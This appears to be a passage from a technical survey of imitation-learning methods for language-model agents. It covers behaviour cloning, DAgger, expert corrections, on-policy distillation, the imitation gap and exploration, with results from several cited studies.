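Accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on, even though Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. To separate the effect of the history's length from the effect of the errors in it, they rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower when they planted more errors, although the history was the same length each time. Larger models were more accurate with long histories that contained no errors, but even models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3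 and Kimi K2, got worse as the share of errors rose.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a transcript full of errors is likely to continue with more errors. If so, an agent could have this weakness before it is trained on any expert trajectories, and training it on more error-free ones might not remove it.

Models trained to reason at length before answering did not show the effect. With this "thinking" mode on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every earlier answer was right. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. These models had been through reinforcement learning, which rewards success rather than likely continuations, and the software removed their earlier reasoning from the history. For models without the thinking mode, deleting older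 turns from the history also helped.

This is good evidence that errors in the text don't necessarily cause more errors, but it may not apply to agents that change their environment. In the adding task, a model can ignore its earlier answers and recompute the total from the words it received. An agent that has bought the wrong product or overwritten a file can't undo that by redoing its reasoning.

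In records of real agent runs, errors cluster. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that in software engineering, 40.4% of the steps right after an incorrect step were also incorrect, compared with 3.0% of those after a correct step. In computer use, the figures were 58.1% and 5.3%. Of the runs with a mistake, 69.5% never solved the task. These ratios probably overstate the effect of a mistake because, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out, errors don't fall on tasks at random. A hard task produces many wrong steps in a row even if none of them causes the next.

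Agents also repair some of their mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0% where they recovered from only some, and 20.6% where they recovered from none. Among pairs of errors in the same run, agents recovered from 56.8% of the later errors, and from 76.0% when both errors were of the same type. So a history containing a mistake and its repair may help an agent, unlike the uncorrected mistakes that Sinha and colleagues planted. That would be a reason to train on examples of recovery, which an expert can supply by continuing from the student's mistakes.

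### Letting the expert finish the student's run

DAgger, the algorithm from the previous section in which the expert labels the states the learner reaches, is awkward with language models. The expert supplies one action per state and never finishes the run, so it produces no patch to test. Labeling also takes a lot of compute, because an expert that answers separately at each of the learner's states has to recompute the intermediate results that a language model normally stores for text it has already read.

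Lauffer and colleagues therefore let the expert take over once and keep control. They call the resulting data *on-policy expert corrections* and collect them as follows:

1. Draw a random turn between 0 and 30, at which the expert will take over.
2. Let the student work on the bug until that turn.
3. Rewrite the history in the expert's format and let the expert finish the run. Nothing tells the expert that another model took the earlier turns.
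4. Discard the run if the patch fails the tests or if the student submitted a patch before the expert took over.
5. Train the student on the expert's turns only. The student's turns remain in the history but don't count towards the loss.

In one of these runs, the bug was in YamlLint, a program that checks configuration files. It was supposed to accept a list of files to ignore but accepted only a single string. The student spent 29 turns reading the same few files in pieces of about 50 lines, several of them more than once, without finding the cause. The expert took over, read two more pieces and found the two places where the code required a string. It then wrote a script to reproduce the bug, changed the code and ran the tests until they passed. From this run, the student can learn what to do after a long, fruitless search, a situation that would be rare in the expert's own runs.

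The student in the main experiment was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model already trained on 2,000 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the expert. Lauffer and colleagues tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from public software projects.

| Further training data | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 cloned runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 cloned runs | 39.0% |
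| 961 corrections and 2,000 cloned runs | 40.0% |

The student trained on the 1,922 runs in the third row did better than the one trained on 3,000 cloned runs. It also fixed 23 more bugs than the one trained on 2,000 cloned runs, which is almost the same amount of data. With 500 bugs, each score has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain. Corrections also beat cloning with the 7-billion-parameter student, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Early experiments suggested that mixing corrections with cloned runs works better than using either alone, perhaps because corrections contain fewer examples of how to begin a task well.

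*Masking* the student's turns, which means leaving them out of the loss, was crucial for the larger model but made no difference for the smaller one. When Lauffer and colleagues trained the larger model on both the student's and the expert's turns, it fixed only 31.8% of the bugs, almost no better than before the extra training. Training the larger model on runs that the student completed alone also hurt it badly, even though all of these runs had passed the tests. The situations the student reached were useful for training even though its actions were poor examples to copy.

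Passing tests was not a sufficient filter for the corrections either. An agent can fix some easy bugs even after repeating itself unnecessarily, and SFT then teaches the student to do the same. Lauffer and colleagues removed every run that repeated an identical action three times in a row or used a file-reading command at least 20 times in a row. The filter removed only 3.6% of the runs for the larger model, but without it the model's score dropped from 40.0% to 36.4%. For the smaller model, the filter removed 8.5% of the runs. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier-to-run set of bugs, that model scored 17% with the filter and 11% without it. It had scored 13.3% before the extra training.

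If drift is the problem, corrections from later in a run should help more, because the student and expert have moved furthest apart by then. Lauffer and colleagues tested this with three sets of 372 corrections, each combined with 372 cloned runs. The student fixed 31% of the bugs after training on corrections in which the expert took over by turn 6, 32.4% with takeovers between turns 7 and 15, and 32.6% with later takeovers. The results follow the predicted order, but they differ by at most eight bugs.

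Lauffer and colleagues measured drift in cloned students but not in students trained on corrections, so they don't show that the corrections reduced it. They also used a judge model to sort the failures, and it found no clear drop in looping compared with cloning. Among the runs that ended without a patch, the agent had got stuck in a loop in 50.0% after training on 3,000 cloned runs and in 53.7% after training on the best mixture. The corrections may have helped for another reason, such as giving the student more varied examples of how to find and fix a bug.

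### Mixing student and expert turn by turn

Li, Qiang and colleagues stayed closer to the original DAgger. At each turn, a random draw determines whether the expert or the student acts. The expert labels every state, regardless of which one acted, and ordinary SFT then trains the student on these labels.

Training had five rounds of 512 tasks each. The expert took every turn in the first round, 80% of turns in the second and 60% in the remaining three. On average, the student took only about 28% of the turns, so most runs stayed fairly close to what the expert would have done. In the original theory, the expert's share can fall towards zero.

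The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the expert was Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. Li, Qiang and colleagues compared their method with SFT on the expert's successful runs and with GRPO, a form of online reinforcement learning that scores several attempts at the same task against each other. They also tried a variant in which the student takes up to 40 turns and the expert then finishes the task. This resembles the corrections above, except that every turn has an expert label. The table shows how many of 466 bugs from SWE-bench Verified each student fixed.

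| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| SFT | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Expert finishes the student's run | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger with turn-by-turn mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The smaller student fixed about 20 more bugs when trained with DAgger than with SFT, and the larger one fixed about 30 more. DAgger also scored highest on 100 held-out tasks from SWE-Gym, the collection that supplied the training tasks. The smaller student solved 17% of these tasks with DAgger and 15% with SFT, while the larger one solved 19% with DAgger and 12% with SFT.

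The low scores for GRPO are weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general. Li, Qiang and colleagues trained it on only 293 tasks, which earlier work had selected for moderate difficulty, while the other methods could use 2,338. GRPO also learns nothing from a task if all its attempts fail, and the untrained students solved very few tasks.

SFT had a disadvantage too, because it had less data. It used only the 684 expert runs that passed the tests, while DAgger kept every run that ended in a valid patch, whether or not the patch worked. To check whether this explained the result, Li, Qiang and colleagues compared the methods at equal numbers of training samples, using the smaller student and 100 bugs from SWE-bench Verified. SFT peaked at 20% and then slipped to 19%, while DAgger kept improving, to 26%. So the amount of data doesn't seem to account for the whole gap.

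Unlike Lauffer and colleagues, this group measured disagreement in the improved students and found it was about 20% lower than after SFT. More of the gain came from better patches than from better form. Both SFT and DAgger students submitted a patch in almost 98% of runs, but syntax or runtime errors accounted for 20.3% of failed patches after SFT and 15.9% after DAgger.

### On-policy distillation and weak students

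In on-policy distillation, the student takes every turn and the expert only grades the result, using the probability that it would have given each token. Thinking Machines uses the difference in log-probability as a reward for the token $x_t$, given all the text $c_t$ before it:

$$r_t = \log \pi_E(x_t \mid c_t) - \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid c_t)$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the expert would have given it 0.05, the reward is about −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. The average reward is the negative of the reverse KL divergence that Li, Qiang and colleagues measured, so the method directly reduces the gap between the student's and the expert's predictions in the states the student reaches.

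The expert has to read each run only once, which takes much less compute than writing it. Thinking Machines used this method to raise a model's score on a mathematics competition from 60%, after SFT on 400,000 examples, to 70% in about 150 training steps. It estimated that SFT alone would have needed about two million examples to reach 70%. The model gives a single written answer to each problem, though, and no environment responds to its mistakes.

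A weak student benefits less because the reward applies only to tokens that the student writes. If it never tries the right command, the expert cannot approve it. Thinking Machines therefore begins with SFT, which can teach a student to write things it would not produce by itself. In the coding experiments, on-policy distillation also started slowly. After about 3,000 training samples, it scored 13% on the set of 100 bugs, compared with 20% for DAgger. Because the untrained student's runs often failed early, much of the expert's grading went to failed attempts.

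The expert's grades may also become less useful after the student makes a mistake. In an example from Thinking Machines, a student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The expert, which could solve the problem itself, penalised the phrases that led to the error but not the wrong final answer, because that answer followed naturally from the text before it. In a long agent run, the expert could grade many turns after an early mistake as reasonable continuations of a bad plan.

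In *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop, the simulated chores, science experiments and shopping from the first section. They measured the expert's perplexity on the student's text, which is high when the expert assigns that text low probability. Perplexity rose from turn to turn and was still high after 200 training steps. They concluded that the student had led the expert into states where its judgement was unreliable. They may be right, but perplexity would also rise if the expert correctly assigned low probability to the student's bad actions.

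Their remedy is to reduce the expert's share of turns gradually from 100% to zero over the first four-fifths of training. Compared with ordinary on-policy distillation, this raised the average success rate from 11.3% to 15.0% for a student with 0.6 billion parameters, from 16.1% to 19.9% with 1.7 billion, and from 21.1% to 25.4% with 4 billion. The smallest student had the largest relative gain, as one would expect if weak students drift furthest.

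The student's success rate improved only when the expert's share of turns fell during training. When that share stayed fixed at 25%, 50% or 75%, the 1.7-billion-parameter student succeeded in 16.1%, 15.6% and 14.8% of tasks, no better than with no expert turns. It earned more partial credit as the expert's share rose, however. Li, Zheng and colleagues think that this student learned to imitate useful intermediate steps but got too little practice at finishing tasks alone. The need to withdraw the expert fits poorly with the coding results, where DAgger beat every alternative even though the expert always took at least 60% of the turns. The two groups used different tasks and losses, so it remains unclear how far the expert should withdraw.

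Other researchers let the student choose the actions and adjust how much they trust the expert. *SAGE-OPD* (2026) applies the expert's grades on selected turns and adjusts their weight on each. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) studies training without a live environment, where the student continues from replayed histories of the expert's runs. This removes the need to run tools but brings back some of the mismatch that on-policy distillation was meant to remove.

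### Corrections that the student can learn

Many of the strongest models are available only through services that return text without token probabilities, which rules out on-policy distillation. These models can still correct an agent in text, but the corrections don't always work. In *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) trained web agents with GPT-5.5 as the expert and tested them on TimeWarp, a set of websites built to resemble different periods of the internet. They first cloned the expert, then tried several ways of improving the clone. The table gives success rates on the version of the sites used in training.

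| Training method | Qwen 3.5 4B | Qwen 3.5 9B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 29.8% | 25.2% | 29.4% |
| GRPO for multi-turn tasks | 30.4% | 26.5% | 20.7% |
| Expert takes over and finishes | 25.6% | 25.0% | 34.3% |
| Expert rewrites the student's mistakes | 41.1% | 34.6% | 39.8% |

Letting the expert finish the run, as Lauffer and colleagues did, helped the Gemma student but not the two Qwen students. This may be because the rest of the run then follows the expert's path, so the student is trained on how to recover from the point of takeover but not on what to do in the states it would have reached by continuing.

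The method in the last row keeps those states. The expert reads a failed run, finds the first mistake, and rewrites the student's output at each step from there on, given the page the student actually saw. In one example, the student had bought a bottle of juice and needed to order a second product, but it clicked on a search box on the confirmation page. The expert replaced the click with a return to the shop and noted the first order's confirmation code, which the student would need at the end. This is close to DAgger applied to saved runs, except that the expert corrects the student's reasoning and notes as well as its actions.

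The wording of the corrections also mattered. Ishmam and Marino found that the student's perplexity was several times higher on the expert's corrections than on its own text, mostly because of the reasoning rather than the action. SFT makes the largest updates on tokens to which the student assigns low probability, so much of the training went into copying the expert's phrasing. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen student reached 41.1% when the expert wrote its corrections in the student's style, using the student's successful runs as examples, and 33.0% when the expert used its own style. The states were the same, so drift can't explain the difference. They also gave more weight to the reasoning that made the corrected action more likely, which accounts for part of the improvement over cloning.

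### What this means for preference learning

The methods that worked all train on the student's own states, with the expert providing either an action to copy or a grade for what the student wrote. None of them requires pairing a better attempt with a worse one. If preference training beats cloning on a long task, the gain may therefore come from training on the student's own states, which an expert could also have labeled, rather than from the preferences. Testing this requires comparing preference training with a correction method that uses the same student and the same number of runs.

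Like DAgger, the other correction methods need an expert that can respond in any state the student reaches, which a scripted solver can do only if it can plan from unusual states. The expert also has to be good at correcting. Ishmam and Marino repeated their experiment with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen student, using the same instructions and failed runs but different models to rewrite the mistakes. The student reached 41.1% with GPT-5.5, 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, and 26.9% with the much smaller Qwen-3.8 27B. The last score is lower than the 29.8% the student had achieved by cloning GPT-5.5 without any corrections.

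## Why does a cloned agent explore too little?

Expert corrections teach an agent what to do after a mistake, but an agent can also fail because it lacks information and doesn't look for it. Cloning can cause this failure of run-time exploration in several ways. The expert may not have needed to look, the recordings may leave out what happens when a search finds nothing, or fine-tuning may leave the model trying too few different things.

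### A mug in one of four cupboards

Suppose a household agent has to fetch a mug from one of four closed cupboards, and the mug is equally likely to be in each. The expert is a program that reads the mug's position from the simulator. In every recording, it opens the correct cupboard and takes the mug.

The clone sees the closed cupboards but not the mug's position. In the recordings, the expert opens each of the four cupboards equally often from the same view of the kitchen, so the clone gets the lowest loss by giving each cupboard a probability of 1/4. This prediction adds $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ to the loss, and more recordings won't reduce it. The clone then opens the right cupboard first in a quarter of its runs. In the other runs it finds an empty cupboard, which appears in none of the recordings, so it hasn't been trained on what to do next.

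| What the clone does after an empty cupboard | Finds the mug within four openings | Average openings needed |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the same cupboard again | 25% | Never finds it in 75% of runs |
| Picks any of the four at random | 68% | 4 |
| Picks one it has not opened yet | 100% | 2.5 |

All three clones have the same loss on the expert's recordings, so a developer who measures only that loss can't tell them apart. A language model's pretraining text includes plenty about people searching kitchens, so the model may well behave like the clone in the last row. If it does, that behavior comes from pretraining, and nothing in the fine-tuning data helps preserve it.

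Foster and colleagues show that a cloned policy's error doesn't grow with the length of the task, but their result assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy. That assumption fails here, because a learner that sees only closed doors can't match an expert that sees what is behind them.

DAgger would solve this problem, even though the expert never searches. If the student opens cupboard 1 during training and finds it empty, the expert names cupboard 2, 3 or 4, each a third of the time. A student that remembers which cupboards it has opened learns to choose among the rest, which is the best possible search strategy in this kitchen.

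Suppose a note on the fridge gives the mug's location. An agent can read the note and open the right cupboard in two steps, while searching 20 cupboards without it takes 10.5 openings on average. But the expert never reads the note and never tells the student to, so neither cloning nor DAgger teaches the student to read it.

### Experts that know more than their students

The difference between what a privileged expert does and what its student learns is called the imitation gap, a term from Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*. Let $S$ be the full condition of the environment and $f(S)$ the part that the student observes. If the student can represent any policy that depends on its observations, then perfect imitation gives

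$$\pi_{\mathrm{IL}}(o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi_{\mathrm{expert}}(S) \mid f(S) = o\right]$$

When the student observes $o$, it takes each action as often as the expert does on average across all the situations that look like $o$ to the student. Weihs and colleagues call this policy averaging. Policy averaging did no harm in the first choice of cupboard, because a random guess was as good as any other, but it can produce very poor behaviour.

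One of their examples is a corridor with a goal at one end. The agent starts in the middle and can see only a short distance. The expert knows where the goal is and walks straight to it, going left in half the runs and right in the other half. Its clone therefore goes left or right at random at every step until it can see one of the ends. If each end is 10 squares away and the agent sees one square ahead, the clone takes 81 steps on average to see an end. An agent that picked a direction and kept walking would need 9.

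In another example, called Poisoned Doors, an agent chooses among several doors. Door 1 gives a reward of 1 and opens with a fixed code, which the agent can learn only by trial and error. Of the remaining doors, one gives a reward of 2 and the others give −2, and their positions change from run to run. The expert knows which door is good and opens it. Its clone picks at random among the doors without a code, for an average reward of −2/3 if there are four doors in total. An agent without the expert's knowledge does best by learning the code and always using door 1, which the expert never opens.

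On this task, imitation methods, including DAgger, scored −0.59. Reinforcement learning alone scored 0 because it never found the code. Imitation followed by or mixed with reinforcement learning scored −0.17, worse than reinforcement learning alone. Weihs and colleagues explain that a student that starts with imitation must unlearn what it copied and then still find the code by chance. Their method, ADVISOR, scored 1. It trains a second student purely by imitation alongside the main one. The main student imitates the expert in states where the second student can predict the expert's action, and learns mostly from reward elsewhere.

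The tasks above were built to show the gap, but more realistic ones show something similar. Weihs and colleagues trained agents to move through simulated homes. When given the coordinates of their destination, agents trained by imitation reached it in 76.7% of runs and those trained by reinforcement learning in 79.0%. When the agents had to find an object of a given type, the success rates were 13.6% for imitation and 31.6% for reinforcement learning. These results are consistent with imitation failing mainly where the agent has to search, although the two tasks also used different simulators and amounts of training.

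A less knowledgeable expert can be a better teacher. In a two-dimensional version of the corridor, students learned a nearly optimal search from an expert that could see exactly as far as they could. They did much worse when the expert could see even slightly further.

A student can't copy a search that nobody demonstrated, so any remedy needs something besides the demonstrations. ADVISOR uses reward. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) does not use reward, and instead combines the demonstrations with prior assumptions about the penalty for exploring to infer when the agent should explore and when it should copy.

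### Mistaking a guess for evidence

In principle, the clone could use what it sees after its first guess to work out what the expert knew, but it can go wrong by treating the guess itself as evidence of that knowledge. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert that knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on its runs learns, correctly, that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. If the model then picks a box at random and treats its own choice like one of the expert's, it becomes certain that this box contains the prize.

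Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*. The expert's action is evidence of where the prize is because the expert knew, but the model's own action is not. In causal inference terms, the model should treat its action as an intervention, something it did to the world, and learn only from what happens next.

They show the effect with five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose a clone starts with no idea which machine is best, plays machine 3 and wins nothing. Compare how well two hypotheses explain this:

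- If machine 3 is the best one, the expert would play it with probability 0.6 and lose with probability 0.25, which gives 0.15.
- If some other machine is the best one, the expert would play machine 3 with probability 0.1 and lose with probability 0.75, which gives 0.075.

Losing on machine 3 therefore doubles the odds the clone assigns to machine 3 being the best, relative to each alternative. Its confidence in machine 3 rises from 20% to 33% after one loss and to 67% after three in a row. An agent that didn't treat its own choices as evidence would drop to 8% after the first loss and about 1% after the third.

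Ortega and colleagues ran each kind of agent three times for 20 rounds. The agents that treated their own actions as evidence settled on the best machine in one run and played mostly a bad one in the other two. Those that treated their actions as interventions tried more machines at first and favoured the best one by the end of every run.

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem in tasks where the hidden fact stays the same throughout a run, so an agent could gradually work it out. It also used a task with five options and noisy feedback on each choice. For some combinations of expert error and feedback noise, the clone picked an option at random and stuck with it, and after 2,000 steps it was still right only a fifth of the time. A small change in either the expert error or the noise could move the clone from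 complete success to this failure. Imitation on the learner's own states matched the expert whenever the feedback contained any information.

The clone did better when the expert made more mistakes. An unreliable expert's choices are weaker evidence, so the clone gives less weight to its own choices and more to the feedback.

Swamy and colleagues also trained simulated robots to run at a speed that the expert knew and the student had to infer. Giving the clone its last five steps as input made it worse, because it tended to repeat its previous action, like the self-driving car that keeps braking. DAgger did not have this problem. A long history can therefore help a language-model agent correct a bad guess or lead it to repeat that guess.

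Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion to do little harm when observations are informative and more when they are ambiguous. An empty cupboard clearly shows that the mug is elsewhere. If the expert had sometimes opened the wrong cupboard by accident, the recordings would show it moving on to another, and the clone could learn to do the same. A web search that returns nothing useful is more ambiguous, because the page may not exist or the query may have been poor.

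The proposed remedy is to have the expert label the states the student reaches, as in DAgger, but for a different reason. In the usual theory, DAgger becomes less useful as the student gets better at predicting the expert. But when the expert knows something the student can't see, cloning remains biased however large the model or dataset. More recordings don't help, because once the student chooses a different action from the expert's, the rest of that recording no longer applies. Another recording that starts with the student's action may come from a run in which the hidden fact was different.

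### The revealing state

DAgger queries the expert but doesn't explore to gain information. Foster and colleagues prove that this can hurt its performance. They take their earlier task with two candidate policies, in which every method's loss grows with the number of steps, and add one state that the expert never visits but that immediately reveals which policy the expert follows.

With $n$ expert runs of $T$ steps each, both cloning and DAgger can still fall short of the expert by at least a constant times $T/n$ in this task. An algorithm that deliberately visits the revealing state matches the expert exactly with probability $1-\delta$, and the number of runs it needs grows only with $\log(1/\delta)$ and doesn't depend on $T$. The cloning result holds even if mistakes are easy to repair, so this algorithm's advantage comes from finding information rather than from avoiding compounding errors.

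This result concerns exploration during training. The expert's policy stays the same, so the learner needs to visit the revealing state only while it is being trained. The example of the note on the fridge requires exploration at run time, because the mug moves and the agent has to read the note every time. Foster and colleagues call their example "somewhat contrived", but software agents often meet similar situations. For example, an expert that already knows a programming interface won't open its documentation, so a student trained on the expert's recordings has no reason to open it either.

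Preference training doesn't automatically solve this problem. If agents ignore the note in both attempts of every pair, the training data contains no preference for reading it. An agent has to read the note in at least one attempt first, whether by chance, because of something the model learned in pretraining, or because a developer asked for it.

### Do the ALFWorld and ScienceWorld experts have hidden information?

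ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, is similar to the cupboard example. Every task begins with finding an object, often by opening drawers or cabinets (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, *ALFWorld*, 2020). The hidden part of the environment is the location of all the objects (*Better than Your Teacher*, 2024). An agent can still learn where to look first, since mugs are more likely to be on shelves or in cabinets than elsewhere.

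The source of the demonstrations determines whether they contain any searching. *NeSyPr* (2025) paired 549 ALFWorld training tasks with optimal plans from a symbolic planner. Such a planner works from a full description of the scene, so its plans go straight to the object. *Better than Your Teacher* deliberately gave its expert, GPT-4o, information that the student lacked, and GPT-4o used it to correct the student's failed runs over four rounds of training. These corrections at least give the student examples of what to do after looking in the wrong place. A stronger model that reads the same text as the student has no such advantage, although it may know more about where people usually keep household objects.

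Shridhar and colleagues compared cloning with DAgger in ALFWorld, using the same experts and the same number of runs. They trained the agents in the text version and tested them in a visual simulator. Across all task types, cloned agents completed 6% of tasks in familiar rooms and 5% in new ones, while agents trained with DAgger completed 19% and 10%. The researchers say the agent learned habits such as searching every kitchen drawer for a knife through trial and error.

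That explanation fits the cupboard example, but the results by task type make it less convincing. In the simplest type, the agent only has to find an object and put it somewhere else, so most of the work is searching. DAgger's lead on these tasks was just 30% to 28% in familiar rooms and 24% to 17% in new ones. Much of its advantage on other task types may come from recovering from ordinary mistakes. Even the DAgger agent tended to repeat a failed command, because the response "Nothing happens" didn't indicate what was wrong. Shridhar and colleagues had to add a search procedure that produced alternative commands after a failure.

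*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) has a different limitation. Its 30 scripted experts solve each task in one standard way. They boil water on the stove, for example, although the simulator would also allow a campfire. A clone of these experts may therefore know only one way to boil water and have no experience of working without a stove. Task descriptions also sometimes include part of what an agent would otherwise have to find, such as that a metal fork is somewhere around the kitchen. However, using a single method doesn't prove that an expert has hidden information. A scripted expert can search for the fork without such information and then test it in the standard way.

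Developers can check how often the expert opens empty containers in any set of demonstrations. If it finds the object on the first try far more often than the visible clues would allow, it probably has information the student won't have. The rationales that GPT-4 added to the ScienceWorld runs deserve the same check. If an expert chose the right room using hidden information about its contents, the rationale has to give some other reason, and the student may learn unjustified confidence.

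### What filtering removes

Even when an expert has to search, filtering may leave few searches in the final data. Suppose an expert doesn't know which of four cupboards holds the mug, opens them in random order and gives up after two. Half of its runs succeed. If developers keep only those, the mug is in the first cupboard opened in half of the remaining runs, compared with a quarter of all runs. The remaining runs include examples of what to do after one empty cupboard, but none of what to do after two. A filter that also prefers short runs would delete many of the searches that succeeded on the second try.

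Filters on individual steps can remove even more. *OffSeeker* (2026) trained a research agent on 33,000 runs in which commercial models searched the live web over many steps, so the data contain plenty of exploration. But the filter checked for invalid tool results and interface errors as well as for correct answers. If such a filter discards every run with an error, the student gets no examples of how to continue after one. Ordinary SFT on the successful path also leaves out the branches that ChatGPT abandoned in ToolBench's search trees.

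Developers can restore some of this material without using preferences. For *Motif 3* (2026), a general-purpose language model, the developers trained a preliminary model and used it to identify decisions that tended to go wrong in failed runs. They then generated similar situations, obtained corrected actions or continuations, and added these to the SFT data alongside complete runs. They trained the final model on the combined data with ordinary fine-tuning.

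### Does fine-tuning narrow what the model tries?

The cloning loss favours the recorded action even when several others would have worked just as well. Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, measured the effect in tic-tac-toe and three larger variants. A program can list all the best moves in these games, so the study could measure accuracy and variety separately. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and sampled eight moves from it on each of 200 boards per game.

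Their measure of variety is entropy, which is zero if the model always plays the same move and higher if it spreads its choices. A more accurate player naturally has less variety, because it avoids bad moves. So Sha and colleagues calculated the highest entropy possible at each level of accuracy. On a board with $n$ legal moves, $k$ of them optimal, a model that plays an optimal move with probability $p$ can reach at most

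$$H_{\max} = h(p) + p\log_2 k + (1-p)\log_2(n-k)$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of a choice between two outcomes with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$. With six legal moves, two of them optimal, and 90% accuracy, the maximum is about 1.57 bits. A model that always plays the same optimal move has an entropy of zero, although it could have alternated between the two without losing any accuracy.

Fine-tuning made the models more accurate but reduced entropy much more than the extra accuracy required. Most of the drop came in the first few passes through the data, before accuracy was high. Writing out reasoning before the move also reduced variety in 21 of 24 comparisons. In the other three, the model was already almost deterministic.

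Part of this result comes from the data. The standard training set gave only one optimal move for each board, so a model that copied it perfectly would show no variety. When Sha and colleagues included every optimal move, the models kept much more variety. With reasoning, they were about as accurate on the training boards as models that had seen only one move per board. This suggests developers can avoid some of the narrowing by recording several good ways to do a task.

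In an extreme case, described in *Fine-Tuning Web Agents*, Caccia, Thakkar and colleagues trained a web agent, Llama-3.1-8B, on successful runs by two larger models. In one experiment, the agent did best after 5,120 training examples and then got much worse. When asked to change the current user, later versions began every run by clicking an element called "a324", which was the example click in the prompt and had nothing to do with the page. They had also mostly stopped writing out their reasoning. As the cupboard example suggests, Caccia and colleagues found that agents that predicted the experts' runs better didn't reliably complete more tasks.

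An agent can lose variety and still search well, however. One that always opens the cupboards in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 has zero entropy but still checks every one. Tic-tac-toe doesn't test run-time exploration, because the whole board is visible. Variety matters more for training-time exploration, since later training can learn only from what the model tries.

Developers might sample eight attempts at the same task to pair a success with a failure. If the clone only ever opens cupboard 1, all eight attempts have the same result and there is nothing to pair. If it instead opens one random cupboard per attempt, there is a 90% chance that the eight attempts include at least one success and one failure.

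Two studies of ordinary language-model training support this concern. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) and *SED-SFT* (2026) both change the SFT loss to preserve variety, and both report better results after reinforcement learning. *SED-SFT* encourages variety only where the model has real alternatives, and it was tested on eight mathematics benchmarks. However, *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that unmodified SFT generalises well if the data contain varied prompts and worked reasoning, so narrow data may contribute to the problem as much as the loss does.

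Agents trained by reinforcement learning can also explore too little. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *When Instinct Guides and Insight Grounds*, measured the entropy of the agent's actions, excluding the reasoning before them. In ALFWorld, a 1.5-billion-parameter model varied its actions less when it reasoned first. After SFT, it succeeded in 39.7% of tasks with reasoning and 19.9% without. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, it succeeded in 72.8% with reasoning and 83.6% without. So reasoning helped the agent choose well but may have limited what it tried during reinforcement learning.

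Zhang and Zhang then had the model act first and explain afterwards early in training, before returning to the usual order. In a separate comparison, this raised success from 73% to 83%. Sampling more randomly raised it only to 75%, so randomness alone accounts for little of the gain.

More variety isn't always better, though. Reinforcement learning achieves little if the model almost never earns a reward, as the WebShop results in the first section showed. A developer needs a clone that succeeds often enough to get useful feedback and varies its actions enough to try something new.

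### Cloning an expert that explores

Most of these problems disappear if the expert has to find things out the same way the student does. *Behavior Cloned Transformers are Neurosymbolic Reasoners* (2022) used scripted experts in simple text games. In one, the player has to solve an arithmetic problem and pick up the matching number of objects. The expert always read the problem first, so the student could learn to read it too.

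On 100 unseen games of each type, the clones scored 0.72 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.20 for an agent trained by reinforcement learning. In the arithmetic game they scored 0.56 without a calculator and 1.00 with one. They could not have reached a perfect score without reading the problem, so their errors without the calculator probably came from the arithmetic. A scripted expert should base its choices on what the student will be able to see, even if the expert could look up the answer.

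A student can even learn to imitate trial-and-error learning. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) recorded reinforcement learning agents throughout their training, from clumsy early attempts to successful late ones. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action from a history that covered several attempts. In one environment, a dark room, the agent had to find an invisible goal on a grid, and the goal changed from task to task. On new tasks, the transformer explored at first and improved from one attempt to the next without any change to its weights. It also improved faster than the agents it had learned from. A similar model trained only on expert runs failed to explore in most of the tasks. Both models learned by imitation, so the difference came from their training data.

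*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a copied strategy for exploring would work on facts that weren't in the training data. The expert first experimented to find out which variables affected which others, then used what it had found to reach a goal. The clone learned only from recordings of the expert. When it could run its own experiments at test time, it applied the expert's strategy to discover and use causal links that had never appeared in those recordings.

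Language models can also learn to explore in this way. In *EVOLvE* (2024), Nie, Su and colleagues gave them repeated choices between options with unknown rewards. Well-understood algorithms for these problems favour options that have given high rewards or that the player has rarely tried. Nie and colleagues used one such algorithm as the expert and taught its behaviour to language models through examples in the prompt and through fine-tuning. Smaller models with this help could explore better than larger ones without it. The method requires a good exploration algorithm to copy, which developers of web or coding agents usually lack.

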